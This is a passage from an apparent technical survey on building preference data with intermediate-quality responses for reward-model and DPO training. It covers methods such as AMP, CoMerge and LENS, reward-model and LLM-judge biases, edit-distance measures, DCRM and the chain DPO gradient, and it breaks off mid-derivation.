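The training results are weaker than those of the human check. Petukhova and Kochmar had another set of pairs, ranked by a formula that adds up MRBench's existing quality labels. The formula's rankings can differ from people's. When a pupil answers 99 to "6 times 9 + 2", it ranks a reply that explains the order of operations above "Great try! What was your first step?", which the annotators preferred.

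A reward model built on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, predicted human preferences with 68% accuracy after training on the formula's pairs and 69% after training on the synthetic pairs, either alone or combined with the formula's. Accuracy was highest, at 74%, after training on the formula's pairs and a single group of synthetic pairs, in which the revision was better either at identifying the mistake or at addressing the misunderstanding.

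Those groups compare an original reply with one improved version, so the best result doesn't depend on the three-level order. It is also the best of many combinations, tested on only 414 pairs, and some other groups lowered accuracy to 67%. In the two larger models, adding the same groups raised accuracy by at most one point. Petukhova and Kochmar show that prompting can produce responses in a reliable order, but not that the middle responses help.

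### Turning a like or dislike into a pair

A user who clicks "like" or "dislike" rates only one response, but preference training needs two. *Quark Medical Alignment* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adapted RMBoost to this problem for Alibaba's medical question-answering service. A reward model first infers what the user probably liked or disliked, using categories such as correctness, completeness and relevance. This step also helps remove misleading clicks. In a sample, 96% of likes but only 76% of dislikes looked reasonable.

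A language model then rewrites the response, a step Xu and colleagues call reverse modification. The model removes or weakens the strengths of a response the user liked and corrects the faults of one the user disliked. The team also generates alternative responses by sampling at different levels of randomness and from different versions of the model. A judge model checks all the pairs.

The label was correct for 92% of pairs that included a response with real user feedback and 83% of fully synthetic pairs. Based on the reported counts, there seem to have been about 100 pairs of each kind, so this is only tentative evidence of a difference.

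The lengths are more worrying. In all 64 of the sampled pairs that started from a liked response, the preferred response was longer, with an average length of 650 versus 400. A reward model could label all of these pairs correctly by picking the longer text. Pairs that started from a disliked response had similar lengths on both sides. The length gap is probably a common problem with degraded responses, because the easiest way to make a good answer worse is to leave things out. Xu and colleagues balance the lengths when they sample the training data, which should at least reduce the effect.

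### Using model size as the ranking

The Olmo recipe assumes that the bigger of two models answers better. With more than two sizes, the same assumption ranks several responses from best to worst. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Automated Multi-level Preference for MLLMs* with models that answer questions about images. Such models often hallucinate, which here means describing things the image doesn't show.

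In the AMP method, four models from the LLaVA family, with 2, 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters, respond to the same image and prompt. The reference response from the dataset ranks highest, for up to five levels in total. Using one family keeps the writing style similar, so the model being trained is less likely to learn a preference for style.

Generating middle responses is appealing partly because it requires no labelling. Ranking five responses by pairwise comparison takes ten judgements per prompt, and the judgements may be inconsistent. In a trial with three responses per prompt, about 14% of human rankings and 11% of rankings by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images, were circular, with A above B, B above C, and C above A.

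Ranking responses by the size of the model that wrote them avoids circularity, but the ranking can be wrong for a particular prompt because bigger models are better only on average. For example, a 34-billion-parameter model may miscount the bicycles in a photo when a 7-billion-parameter model counts them correctly. Wrong rankings are more common between models of similar ability, so adding more levels makes comparisons between neighbouring levels less reliable.

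Zhang and colleagues therefore re-rank the responses automatically. The program extracts noun phrases from the reference and from each response, such as "a white motorhome, which is parked on a street". It converts them to embeddings with the text half of CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space. For each phrase in the reference, it looks for the most similar phrase in the response and counts a match if the similarity is above 0.85:

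$$\text{Acc}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\Big[\max_n\,\cos(f_m,g_n)>0.85\Big].$$

$M$ is the number of phrases in the reference, $f_m$ and $g_n$ are the embeddings of a reference phrase and a response phrase, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The program repeats the calculation with the sentences that contain the phrases and averages the two results.

This score measures how much of the reference a response covers. It doesn't penalize invented details, which is an odd weakness in a check meant to reduce hallucination. A response that mentions everything in the reference and also invents a car scores the same as it would without the car, because the sum leaves out the extra phrase.

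Even so, re-ranking helped considerably, evidently because the size-based order contained mistakes. On MMHal-Bench, a test of hallucination, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the size-based order hallucinated in 49% of its answers. The rate was 35% after re-ranking and 44% when GPT-4V ranked the same responses instead.

The number of levels seemed to matter too. The hallucination rate was 47% with two levels, 42% with three, 35% with four and 41% with five. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a fifth level adds too much noise. But they tried different sets of models for each number of levels and reported only the best. If the reference response is always included, there are four possible four-level sets and six three-level sets, but only one five-level set, so the five-level result couldn't benefit from this selection.

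More levels also mean more training pairs. AMP trains on every pair in a chain, so four levels give six comparisons per prompt and two levels give one. Some of the improvement could come simply from training on more bad responses.

### Partly trained models as the middle

A model usually improves during training, so a copy saved partway through might supply middle responses. In AMP, Zhang and colleagues tried a version of this by fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5-7B on 30,000, 60,000 and 90,000 examples to produce three increasingly able models. They placed these models' responses between the original model's response and the reference. This gave a hallucination rate of 48%, or 41% with re-ranking. Using responses from models of different sizes gave a lower rate, 35%, perhaps because an extra 30,000 examples often change a model's answer very little.

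Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CoMerge*, tested an intermediate model more directly, as part of a method for merging several specialised models into one. Their five specialised models, for safety, instruction-following, maths, coding and multilingual tasks, were all fine-tuned from the same base model. The naive way to merge them is to add up the changes that fine-tuning made to the base model's parameters and multiply the sum by a constant. These changes can conflict, so the merged model may lose some of the specialised models' abilities.

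CoMerge adjusts how strongly each expert's changes count in each part of the network, using between 1,265 and 1,445 merging weights depending on the base model. It learns these weights with DPO, treating the relevant expert's response to a prompt as preferred and the naive merge's response as dispreferred. Zheng and colleagues then made two new sets of pairs, using an intermediate CoMerge model's responses as middle responses. In one set, the expert's response is preferred to the intermediate model's, and in the other, the intermediate model's response is preferred to the naive merge's.

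They mixed the new pairs with the original ones in various proportions. A score of 1 in the table means the merged model did as well as the experts on average.

| Training pairs | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Original pairs only | 0.9706 | 0.9338 |
| 8 parts original, 2 parts expert over intermediate | 0.9619 | 0.9358 |
| 8 parts original, 2 parts intermediate over naive | 0.9778 | 0.9230 |
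| 8 parts original, 1 part of each | 0.9733 | 0.9416 |
| Intermediate over naive only | 0.9644 | – |
| Expert over intermediate only | – | 0.8884 |

The best mixtures gained 0.0072 and 0.0078. For Llama, that is about as much as the score varied across repeats of the original training with different random seeds (from 0.9665 to 0.9727). The two models also differed in which new comparison was useful. Preferring the intermediate response to the naive one helped Llama and hurt Gemma. Without the original pairs, both models did worse than the baseline.

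Zheng and colleagues didn't train on both new sets together without the original pairs. That run would have shown whether two finer comparisons can replace a coarse one.

The original labeling also assumes that the expert always answers better than the naive merge. When DeepSeek-V3.2 graded the responses out of ten for the Gemma experiment, it scored the naive merge's response higher in 1,086 of 5,000 pairs (22%), and by at least three points in 415 of them. An intermediate model is presumably closer to both of the others than they are to each other, so even more of its pairs may be mislabeled, but DeepSeek-V3.2 didn't grade those.

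Correcting the labels didn't help. Reversing all 1,086 pairs lowered the score from 0.9338 to 0.9152. Reversing only the 415 clearest cases gave 0.9322, and deleting those 415 gave 0.9281. By contrast, re-ranking made a large difference with AMP. Zheng and colleagues think that general quality scores miss the specific damage that merging does. The judge may also have often been wrong.

Their other experiments suggest that the kind of weakness in a response matters as well as the amount. On Llama-3.1-8B, taking the dispreferred responses from the base model instead of the naive merge reduced the score from 0.9968 to 0.9497. The naive merge makes the mistakes that training needs to remove from CoMerge, while the base model makes different ones. By the same logic, a middle response from an unrelated mid-strength model could have the right quality and still train the model on the wrong differences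 between responses.

### Adding noise to embeddings

All the methods so far generate text, which is slow. *Limited Preference Data?* (Tao, Du and Li, 2025) instead generates embeddings directly. Its method, LENS, is for training reward models when preference pairs are scarce.

LENS first runs each prompt and response through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and records the last layer's activations as an embedding. It then trains a variational autoencoder, a pair of small networks, on these embeddings. The encoder compresses each embedding into a region of a 16-dimensional space, and the decoder turns points from that space back into full embeddings. The training loss penalises inaccurate reconstruction, keeps the smaller space smooth, and pushes preferred and dispreferred responses apart.

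To make a new example, LENS takes the compressed form $z$ of an existing response, adds random noise $\eta$, and decodes the result:

$$\hat e=g(z+\eta),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,s^2 I).$$

Here $g$ is the decoder and $s$ sets the amount of noise. LENS keeps the most plausible of the noisy points. It then pairs preferred embeddings, both real and synthetic, with dispreferred ones and trains a small network to score the preferred embedding higher.

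LENS generates new points around the preferred response and around the dispreferred one, and gives each point the label of the response it came from. This produces many more examples of the same two levels but no middle responses. To create those, a method would interpolate between the preferred and dispreferred responses.

Tao and colleagues prove that the order mostly survives the noise. With high probability,

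$$r^*(\hat e^+)-r^*(\hat e^-)\;\ge\;r^*(e^+)-r^*(e^-)-O\big(s\sqrt d\big)-O(\epsilon),$$

where $e^+$ and $e^-$ are the original preferred and dispreferred embeddings, $\hat e^+$ and $\hat e^-$ are the synthetic ones, $d$ is the number of dimensions of the small space, and $\epsilon$ is the autoencoder's reconstruction error. The function $r^*$ is the best scorer that a small network of this kind could learn from unlimited data of the same sort. In words, the gap between the synthetic responses is at least the original gap minus a penalty for noise and a penalty for imperfect reconstruction.

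The synthetic pair keeps its order if the original gap is large, but when the gap is small, the right-hand side can be negative and the theorem then gives no guarantee. Middle responses have small gaps by design, so a similar guarantee for them would be much weaker. The theorem is also about the order under $r^*$, which could differ from the order people would choose.

The experiments started with 1,000 preference pairs from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness. For each test prompt, Llama generated 16 responses, and a stronger reward model scored the one that the new reward model rated highest. The average score was 1.43 without synthetic data and 2.20 after LENS expanded the dataset eightfold. When generated text was used for the eightfold expansion instead, the average was 1.73 for the same small network and 1.93 for a reward model with all of its parameters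 trained.

A moderate amount of noise worked best, because too little produces near-copies and too much breaks the order. At a fourfold expansion, a noise variance of 0.01 gave a score of 1.96, compared with 1.63 for 0.001 and 1.51 for 1. The autoencoder is also necessary, because adding noise directly to Llama's embeddings barely helped, with a score of 1.46 after an eightfold expansion.

LENS generated the data for the eightfold expansion in 0.2 hours, compared with 3.6 hours for text, which makes it 18 times faster. Including training, the total fell from 5.2 hours to 0.4. Tao and colleagues also describe the generator as 16,000 times smaller, with half a million parameters instead of 8 billion, but this compares only the parts that create new examples. LENS still needs the 8-billion-parameter model to embed the original responses.

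The synthetic embeddings can't train a language model directly, because DPO needs the probability of each token in a response and an embedding has no tokens. They can only help by improving the reward model. To test this, Tao and colleagues used two reward models, one trained with LENS and one with synthetic text, to pick the best of 16 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. They fine-tuned a copy of Llama on each set of picks, and GPT-4 preferred the LENS-based copy's answers 61% of the time.

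Interpolating between the embeddings of two responses could add little to what a reward model learns from the original pair. Suppose the model is linear, so that it scores an embedding by multiplying each number by a fixed weight and adding up the results. The midpoint between two embeddings then scores exactly the average of the two, and it differs from either end by half the original difference, in the same direction. The pairs it forms would therefore teach the model nothing more about which features matter. A non-linear model could learn more from intermediate points, but their true quality may not rise steadily from one end to the other.

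## Measuring quality and edit distance

Testing whether a response is intermediate in quality takes two comparisons, to check that it is better than the dispreferred response and worse than the preferred one. Edit distance measures how much of the wording changed, so it can't show which response is better.

### Reward-model scores

The cheapest quality test is to score all three responses with a reward model and check that

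$$r(x,y_l)<r(x,y_m)<r(x,y_w).$$

Each set of three has to pass on its own, because many sets can fail even when the order is correct on average, as in FIGA's data. Scores have the advantage of also estimating the size of each step.

Reward models respond to more than quality. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on school maths questions. Each question had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (about 170 words on average) and a padded version of the correct answer (about 480 words). A reward model without length bias would prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether or not it was padded, but none of the five did. The oldest performed at chance when the correct answer was short but usually picked it when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove length bias, penalised the padding.

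A reward model's bias for or against length can spoil a test of middle responses. In the Eiffel Tower example, the preferred response differs from the middle one only by an added phrase, so a reward model that penalizes length might rank the middle response first. A reward model that favors length would rank the two correctly, but only because the preferred response is longer.

Hedging also affects scores. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the five models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. An edit that only makes a response sound more confident can therefore look like an improvement.

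Reward models can be corrected for length, but the correction can lower accuracy. Fein and colleagues removed the direction in each reward model's internal activations that separates padded answers from short ones. This cut the average correlation between length and reward from 0.10 to 0.04 on one set of prompts, while accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews evidence that balancing lengths in a reward model's training data had worse side effects, lowering overall accuracy and more than doubling the failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer response.

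### Judge verdicts in both orders

A judge model can grade each response separately or compare two directly, and the results often conflict. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 650 questions with six answers each. In the easy version, the answers came from six models of very different ability. In the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six, so they were close in quality, as neighbouring responses in a chain are. GPT-5-Chat's separate grades matched its direct comparisons for 78% of easy pairs but only 42% of hard ones, and no other judge did better on the hard pairs. Some of the mismatch may come from ties, because a coarse grading scale gives many close answers the same grade.

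Direct comparison is prone to position bias, where the verdict depends on which response comes first in the prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to run each comparison twice, swapping the order of the responses for the second run. If both runs pick the same response, that response wins. Otherwise, the comparison counts as a tie.

Judging each pair in both orders matters most when the two responses are close in quality. Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts in the two orders conflicted for 7% of Feng and colleagues' easy pairs and 25% of the hard ones. GPT-4o-mini's conflicted for 16% and 50%. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) also reports that position bias is strongest when the quality gap is small.

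More recent judges still have the problem, to very different degrees. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used a benchmark of summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 908 order-dependent verdicts, 794 of which favoured whichever summary came second. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 142 and favoured one position much less strongly. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which tested eight judges on responses containing advertisements, found an average swap error of 31%, with 24% for the best judge.

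Grading responses one at a time doesn't completely avoid position bias, because a judge can favour a grade for its place in the list of options. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that GPT-OSS-20B picked the first option too often and Gemma-3-27B the fifth. Rotating the options evened this out, but improved agreement with people only for judges that started with a strong bias.

The full check of a middle response takes four verdicts, because the judge compares it with both the dispreferred and the preferred response, each in both orders. A judge that always picks the second response fails this check, and one that picks at random passes one time in 16. But a judge that always picks the longer response gives the same verdict in both orders, so swapping can't expose length bias. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests instructing the judge to penalise unnecessary length.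 The newer reward models overcorrect, which is a reason to test such an instruction before relying on it.

Judges can also rank three responses in a circle, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), GPT-4 Turbo's preferences generally became less consistent in this way as the models under comparison got closer in ability. The swap check seems to catch most inconsistencies, judging by Feng and colleagues' figures. They collected 30 verdicts per question, two for each of the 15 pairs of six answers, and counted how many would have to change to produce a consistent ranking. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the hard version, the average was 4.08. Pairs with conflicting verdicts account for at least 3.75 of those changes, so circles among the other pairs account for at most 0.33.

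A judge may also be inconsistent because it applies different criteria to different pairs of answers to the same question. Feng and colleagues had the judge write its criteria once per question and use them for every pair, which reduced conflicting verdicts by 16%. This method would be easy to apply to a chain, where the criteria ought to be the same at every step.

### Human agreement

People are inconsistent too. When 20 graduate students judged a sample of Feng and colleagues' questions, their verdicts conflicted for 15% of easy pairs and 33% of hard ones. A different student judged each order of a pair, so these figures include ordinary disagreement between people and can't be fairly compared with a single model's. The hard comparisons also took an average of 10.4 minutes each, which is too slow for checking a large dataset.

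Having people annotate a sample is affordable, though, and can reveal biases that a judge and a reward model share. The annotators shouldn't know which response is supposed to be better. If they agree with the intended order in 92 of 100 randomly chosen pairs, the true agreement rate is probably between 85% and 96%. Sampling the lower and upper comparisons separately is useful because a good overall rate could hide a poor rate for one of them.

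### Scoring data with the model that made it

Having the same model write the middle response and then check it is risky, as Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) show in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and trained copies of two smaller models on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the smaller ones.

Li and colleagues' leakage score measures how much a judge favours the student model trained on its own answers. Suppose GPT-4o gives its student a 60% win rate and Gemini gives the same student 40%. The average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. The score is the average of this result and the equivalent one for Gemini's student. For GPT-4o and Gemini, it was 23.6% with Mistral-7B as the student and 27.9% with Qwen-2.5-14B. For GPT-4o and Llama it was close to zero, so the bias isn't universal.

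Using a different model as the judge may not prevent bias if the two models are related. Li and colleagues count two models as related if they are the same model, if one was trained from the other or on its output, or if they belong to the same family. Reward models can have similar biases. Fein and colleagues found that rewards rose or fell with how typical a response was of a particular language model's writing. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some models.

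These studies didn't test middle responses, but a judge's bias towards its own wording would probably affect them too. If GPT-4o edits a small model's dispreferred answer to make the middle response, an unrelated model writes the preferred response, and GPT-4o judges all three, the bias would help the middle response beat the dispreferred one even if the edit fixed nothing. It could also place the middle response above the preferred one.

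### Levenshtein distance

The usual form of edit distance is Levenshtein distance, which gives every insertion, deletion and substitution a cost of 1. To compute it, let $D(i,j)$ be the distance between the first $i$ words of one text and the first $j$ words of the other. Then

$$D(i,j)=\min\begin{cases}D(i-1,j)+1\\ D(i,j-1)+1\\ D(i-1,j-1)+c\end{cases}$$

where $c$ is 0 if word $i$ of the first text matches word $j$ of the second, and 1 otherwise. The three lines correspond to deleting a word, inserting one, and keeping or substituting one. The calculation starts from $D(i,0)=i$ and $D(0,j)=j$, since turning a text into nothing takes one deletion per word.

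In the Eiffel Tower example, correcting "1899" to "1889" takes one substitution, and adding "for the World's Fair in Paris" takes six insertions. Dividing by the number of words in the longer text makes the distances comparable across responses of different lengths. Punctuation and capital letters don't count here.

| Pair | Word edits | Edits ÷ longer length | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
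| Dispreferred and middle | 1 | 0.14 | 0.75 |
| Middle and preferred | 6 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| Dispreferred and preferred | 7 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

Edit distance doesn't measure quality. The single edit corrects the fact, while the six edits only add detail. Changing "1899" to "1789" would also take one edit, but it would make the answer worse.

The raw distances can show whether the editor introduced wording that appears in neither of the other two responses. The two steps always add up to at least the direct distance, and a much larger sum means the editor has introduced such wording. Here the sum equals the direct distance exactly (1 + 6 = 7), so going through the middle response takes no extra edits. The divided distances don't add up in this way, so they can't serve for this test.

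Edit distance also depends on the unit. In characters, the correction still counts as 1 edit, but the added phrase counts as 30. Any reported edit distance therefore needs to include its unit, whether characters, words or tokens.

### Other measures of distance

Jaccard overlap is the number of distinct words that two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words in either:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

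The dispreferred and middle responses share six distinct words out of eight, which gives 0.75. The measure is quick to compute, but it ignores word order and repetition, so "Paris is bigger than Lyon" and "Lyon is bigger than Paris" have an overlap of 1.

Embedding similarity compares the meanings of two texts instead of their words. It is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings $u$ and $v$, $u\cdot v/(\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert)$. A paraphrase that shares few words with the original should still score as similar, but the measure can miss the small corrections that separate a middle response from a dispreferred one.

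*Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026) compared original texts with two variants, a near-copy with one altered fact and a rewrite that kept every fact. An embedding model placed the altered copy closer to the original in 99.58% of 8,327 cases. Average similarity to the original was 0.99 for the altered copies and 0.83 for the rewrites. The rewrites were about five times as long as the originals, which made the comparison harder, but a similarity of 0.99 for a text with a wrong fact is a problem regardless. Training the model on such cases reduced the error rate to about 70%. Negation can be just as hard to detect. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example where adding "not" to a sentence about research funding leaves the similarity at 0.98.

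Embedding models are particularly weak at handling numbers. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 of them on questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in the number. On average, the models placed the correct answer closer to the question 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With four-digit whole numbers, they did no better than chance. The test excluded dates, but the result gives little reason to trust the models to tell 1889 from 1899. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) suggests a reason. For 19 of 24 models, similarity correlated more strongly with how alike two numbers look than with how close they are in value.

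Distance can also depend on the model in training. The difference in log-probability under the reference model is

$$p_\Delta=\big|\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)\big|.$$

Suppose the reference model gives "1889" a probability of 0.6 and "1899" a probability of 0.03, and the rest of the response is equally likely either way. The difference is then $\log 20$, or about 3. This measure misses differences between responses that happen to be equally probable, even if they have no words in common. It also tends to grow when one response is much longer, because every extra token lowers the total log-probability. (A further measure, CHES similarity, compares the model's internal representations of two responses.)

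### DCRM: how much of the difference is useful

A large reward margin is more informative if it comes from a small change. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, turn this idea into a single number, the distance-calibrated reward margin:

$$\text{DCRM}(y_w,y_l)=\frac{\sigma(r_\Delta)-0.5}{e_\Delta+p_\Delta+1}.$$

Here $r_\Delta=r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)$ is the reward margin, $e_\Delta$ is the Levenshtein distance in tokens, and $p_\Delta$ is the difference in log-probability. Subtracting 0.5 makes the result zero when the two rewards are equal and negative when $y_l$ has the higher reward. The 1 in the denominator keeps the denominator from reaching zero.

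In the Eiffel Tower example, suppose again that the correction raises the reward by 3 and the extra phrase raises it by 1. Let the log-probability difference be 3 for the lower pair, 10 for the upper pair and 7 for the original pair, and count each word as one token. DCRM is then 0.091 for the lower pair, 0.014 for the upper pair and 0.032 for the original pair.

Adding the middle response produced one pair that is better than the original by this measure and one that is worse. Something similar will usually happen, because reward gaps add up along a chain, and edit distances roughly do too if the middle response adds no unnecessary edits. The original pair's ratio is therefore close to a weighted average of the two new ratios, so it usually falls between them. On this view, a middle response is useful mainly because it separates the informative part of a comparison from the rest, and a trainer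 might keep only the better of the two new pairs.

Huang and Goyal tested ordinary pairs instead of chains. They built three types of dataset from the 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts. In the same-source type, one model writes five responses to each prompt, and a reward model picks the best and worst. In the different-source type, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B write one response each, and the reward model labels them. The fixed-label type contains the same Gemma and Mistral responses but always labels Gemma's as preferred, because Gemma is the stronger model. The reward model preferred Mistral's response in about 30% of these pairs.

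These results are for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which started with a length-controlled win rate of 12.6% on AlpacaEval. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, so the win rates aren't comparable with those in other studies.

| Dataset | Edit distance | Log-prob. difference | Reward margin | DCRM (× 10⁻⁵) | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same source: Llama-2 itself | 427 | 32 | 0.028 | 4.54 | 22.4% |
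| Same source: Gemma-2-9B | 370 | 92 | 0.017 | 2.87 | 15.9% |
| Same source: Mistral-7B | 526 | 159 | 0.021 | 1.59 | 15.5% |
| Different sources, reward-model labels | 542 | 226 | 0.020 | 1.13 | 14.1% |
| Different sources, fixed labels | 542 | 226 | 0.010 | 0.43 | 13.3% |

The win rates rank in the same order as the DCRM values. With fixed labels, the trained model picked up emojis and bold text, which were more common in Gemma's responses. Huang and Goyal say that fixed labels left the models worse than before training, but the evidence is mixed. Llama-2's length-controlled win rate rose slightly while its raw win rate fell. For Llama-3.2-1B, which started at 14.2%, the paper gives 10.3% in one table and 17.8% in another for what should be the same run.

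Across a wider set of datasets, the correlation between DCRM and the performance gain was 0.59 for AlpacaEval, 0.49 for Arena-Hard and only 0.20 for MT-Bench, which tests conversations with several turns. On AlpacaEval, the separate components had correlations of −0.51 for edit distance, −0.55 for log-probability difference and 0.43 for reward margin, so the full formula is only a little more predictive than log-probability difference alone. One confounder is that the dataset with the highest DCRM consists of the model's own responses, which might be better training data for other reasons.

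A cleaner test keeps the source of the responses fixed and changes only how they are paired. Best-of-N-squared pairing computes DCRM for every possible pair among N responses to a prompt and keeps the pair with the highest DCRM. The usual approach pairs the highest-reward response with the lowest-reward one. For Llama-3.2-1B, best-of-N-squared pairing raised the win rate from 22.8% to 24.8% with the model's own responses, and from 19.4% to 21.7% with Mistral's. For Llama-2, the win rate stayed at 22.4% with its own responses and rose about two points with Mistral's.

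The gains looked larger in the different-source setting, from 20.0% to 24.5% for Llama-3.2-1B, but the original dataset had only one response per source. Selecting the pairs with the largest reward margin from the same enlarged pool already gave 21.7%. For Llama-2, Huang and Goyal report 16.2% with the largest margin and 16.8% with DCRM, so most of the Llama-2 improvement came from having more responses.

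With Llama-2's own responses, removing the reward margin from the DCRM formula lowered the win rate most, from 22.4% to 14.8%, because the method then picks the two most similar responses regardless of quality. Removing the log-probability difference changed the win rate only slightly, to 22.1%, and removing edit distance raised it to 24.0%, although the Arena-Hard score fell. Pairs therefore need to differ in quality as well as be similar, and DCRM depends heavily on the reward model judging that quality correctly.

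### Alignment potential: what the model has yet to learn

A pair can have a clear quality gap and still teach the model little, because the model already ranks the two responses correctly. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, propose a metric that takes this into account. In the ideal solution to the problem that DPO addresses, the model's implicit reward margin equals the external margin from the reward model. The gap between the two margins is therefore an estimate of what remains to be learned:

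$$M_{AP}=\big|r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big|-\big|\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big|.$$

A pair scores high if the reward model sees a large difference and the model in training sees almost none.

The absolute values guard against reward-model errors. In one example, the reward model preferred a wrong answer by 6.2, while the language model preferred the correct answer by 5.5. Without absolute values, the score would be 6.2 − (−5.5) = 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average, and the mislabelled pair would look valuable. With them, the score is 0.7, below the average of about 1.3.

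Before DPO training, every implicit reward is zero, so the metric would reduce to the external margin. Huang and colleagues instead use the implicit reward from SimPO, a related training method. This reward is $\beta$ times the average log-probability per token, so $\beta$ sets the balance between the two margins and has to be tuned. Raising $\beta$ gives the implicit margin more weight, and at either extreme only one margin affects the metric.

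They used the metric to choose the best 40% of pairs from existing datasets, about 24,000. Training on these pairs instead of a random 40% raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 2.5 points for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 6.2 points for Gemma-2-9B. The metric also beat selection by either margin alone. They prove that choosing the pairs with the largest gap can more than halve the number of training steps. However, the proof covers a simplified setting with known true rewards and a version of the metric without the two separate absolute values.

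For middle responses, the metric could help decide which of the two new pairs to train on. If the model barely distinguishes 1889 from 1899 but already favours the fuller answer, the lower pair is more useful. But the metric can't detect a pair in the wrong order, because it takes the absolute value of the margin. If the reward model scores the middle response above the preferred one, a margin of −2 becomes 2, and the reversed pair looks as good as a correct one. Huang and colleagues avoided this because their labels came from the reward model itself, but with a middle response, the order needs to be checked before the metric is used.

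### A checking procedure

These measures suggest a procedure for each set of three responses:

1. Confirm both orderings. A judge unrelated to the models that wrote the responses compares the middle response with each of the others, in both presentation orders and with the same criteria throughout. All four verdicts have to match the intended order. A reward model can provide a second opinion.
2. Measure both distances, from the dispreferred response to the middle one and from the middle one to the preferred one. A distance of zero means that the middle response is a copy. If the two add up to far more than the direct distance, the editor has rewritten too much.
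3. Compare the lengths of all three. Across the dataset, count how often the better response in a pair is the longer one. If it nearly always is, repeat the order check on pairs of similar length to see whether the verdicts depend on length.
4. Discard the middle response if it fails, and have people check about 100 pairs from each of the two comparisons among those that pass.

If only the middle response fails, the original pair can stay in the dataset. A set that passes is also some evidence for the original label, since the preferred response beat the middle one, which beat the dispreferred one.

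Discarding failures can distort the dataset, because some kinds of prompt fail more often than others. Djuhera and colleagues built a mixture from five datasets by keeping pairs with well-written prompts, fairly high reward scores and a preference order that the reward model confirmed. A Llama-3.1-8B model trained on this mixture averaged 54.2 over 14 benchmarks, only slightly above the 54.0 for the best original dataset, and the instruction-following score fell from 80.4 to 79.4. The filters had removed too many information-seeking and reasoning prompts. Adding back about 20,000 pairs, selected partly by task type, raised the average to 56.0 and the instruction-following score to 81.1.

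## How training uses a middle response

The simplest way to train on a middle response is to run DPO on the two new pairs. The preferred response beats the middle one in the upper pair, and the middle one beats the dispreferred one in the lower pair. Writing $\hat r_w$, $\hat r_m$ and $\hat r_l$ for the implicit rewards of the three responses, the loss for one prompt is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{chain}}=-\log\sigma(\hat r_w-\hat r_m)-\log\sigma(\hat r_m-\hat r_l).$$

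### What a chain changes in DPO

Let $a=\sigma(\hat r_m-\hat r_w)$ be the weight that DPO gives to the upper pair and $b=\sigma(\hat r_l-\hat r_m)$ the weight it gives to the lower one. Adding the two gradients and collecting the terms for each response gives

$$-\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{chain}}=\beta\big[a\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w)+(b-a)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_m)-b\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l)\big].$$

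The upper pair pushes the probability of the middle response down and the lower pair pushes it up, so only the difference $b-a$ matters.

At the first step every implicit reward is zero, so $a$ and $b$ are both one half and the middle term vanishes. What remains is exactly the gradient of the original pair. This takes back some of what the Eiffel Tower example seemed to promise. Each new pair does isolate one change, but the two gradients add up to the one that mixes them. (This assumes that both pairs are in the same batch and that the trainer adds their losses. Averaging them would halve the step, and a schedule that puts easy pairs before hard ones would break the cancellation.)

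The chain and the original pair begin to affect training differently later on. Suppose the implicit rewards of the best, middle and worst responses have reached 2, 1 and 0. The original pair has a gap of 2, so DPO gives it a weight of $\sigma(-2)=0.119$. Each pair in the chain has a gap of 1 and gets a weight of $\sigma(-1)=0.269$. The terms for the middle response still cancel, but the chain now pushes the best and worst responses apart 2.3 times as hard as the original pair does.

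A trainer can get the same effect without any new text. If the middle response stays halfway between the ends, the two terms of the chain's loss are equal, and

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{chain}}=-2\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{2}\big(\log\rho_w-\log\rho_l\big)\Big),$$

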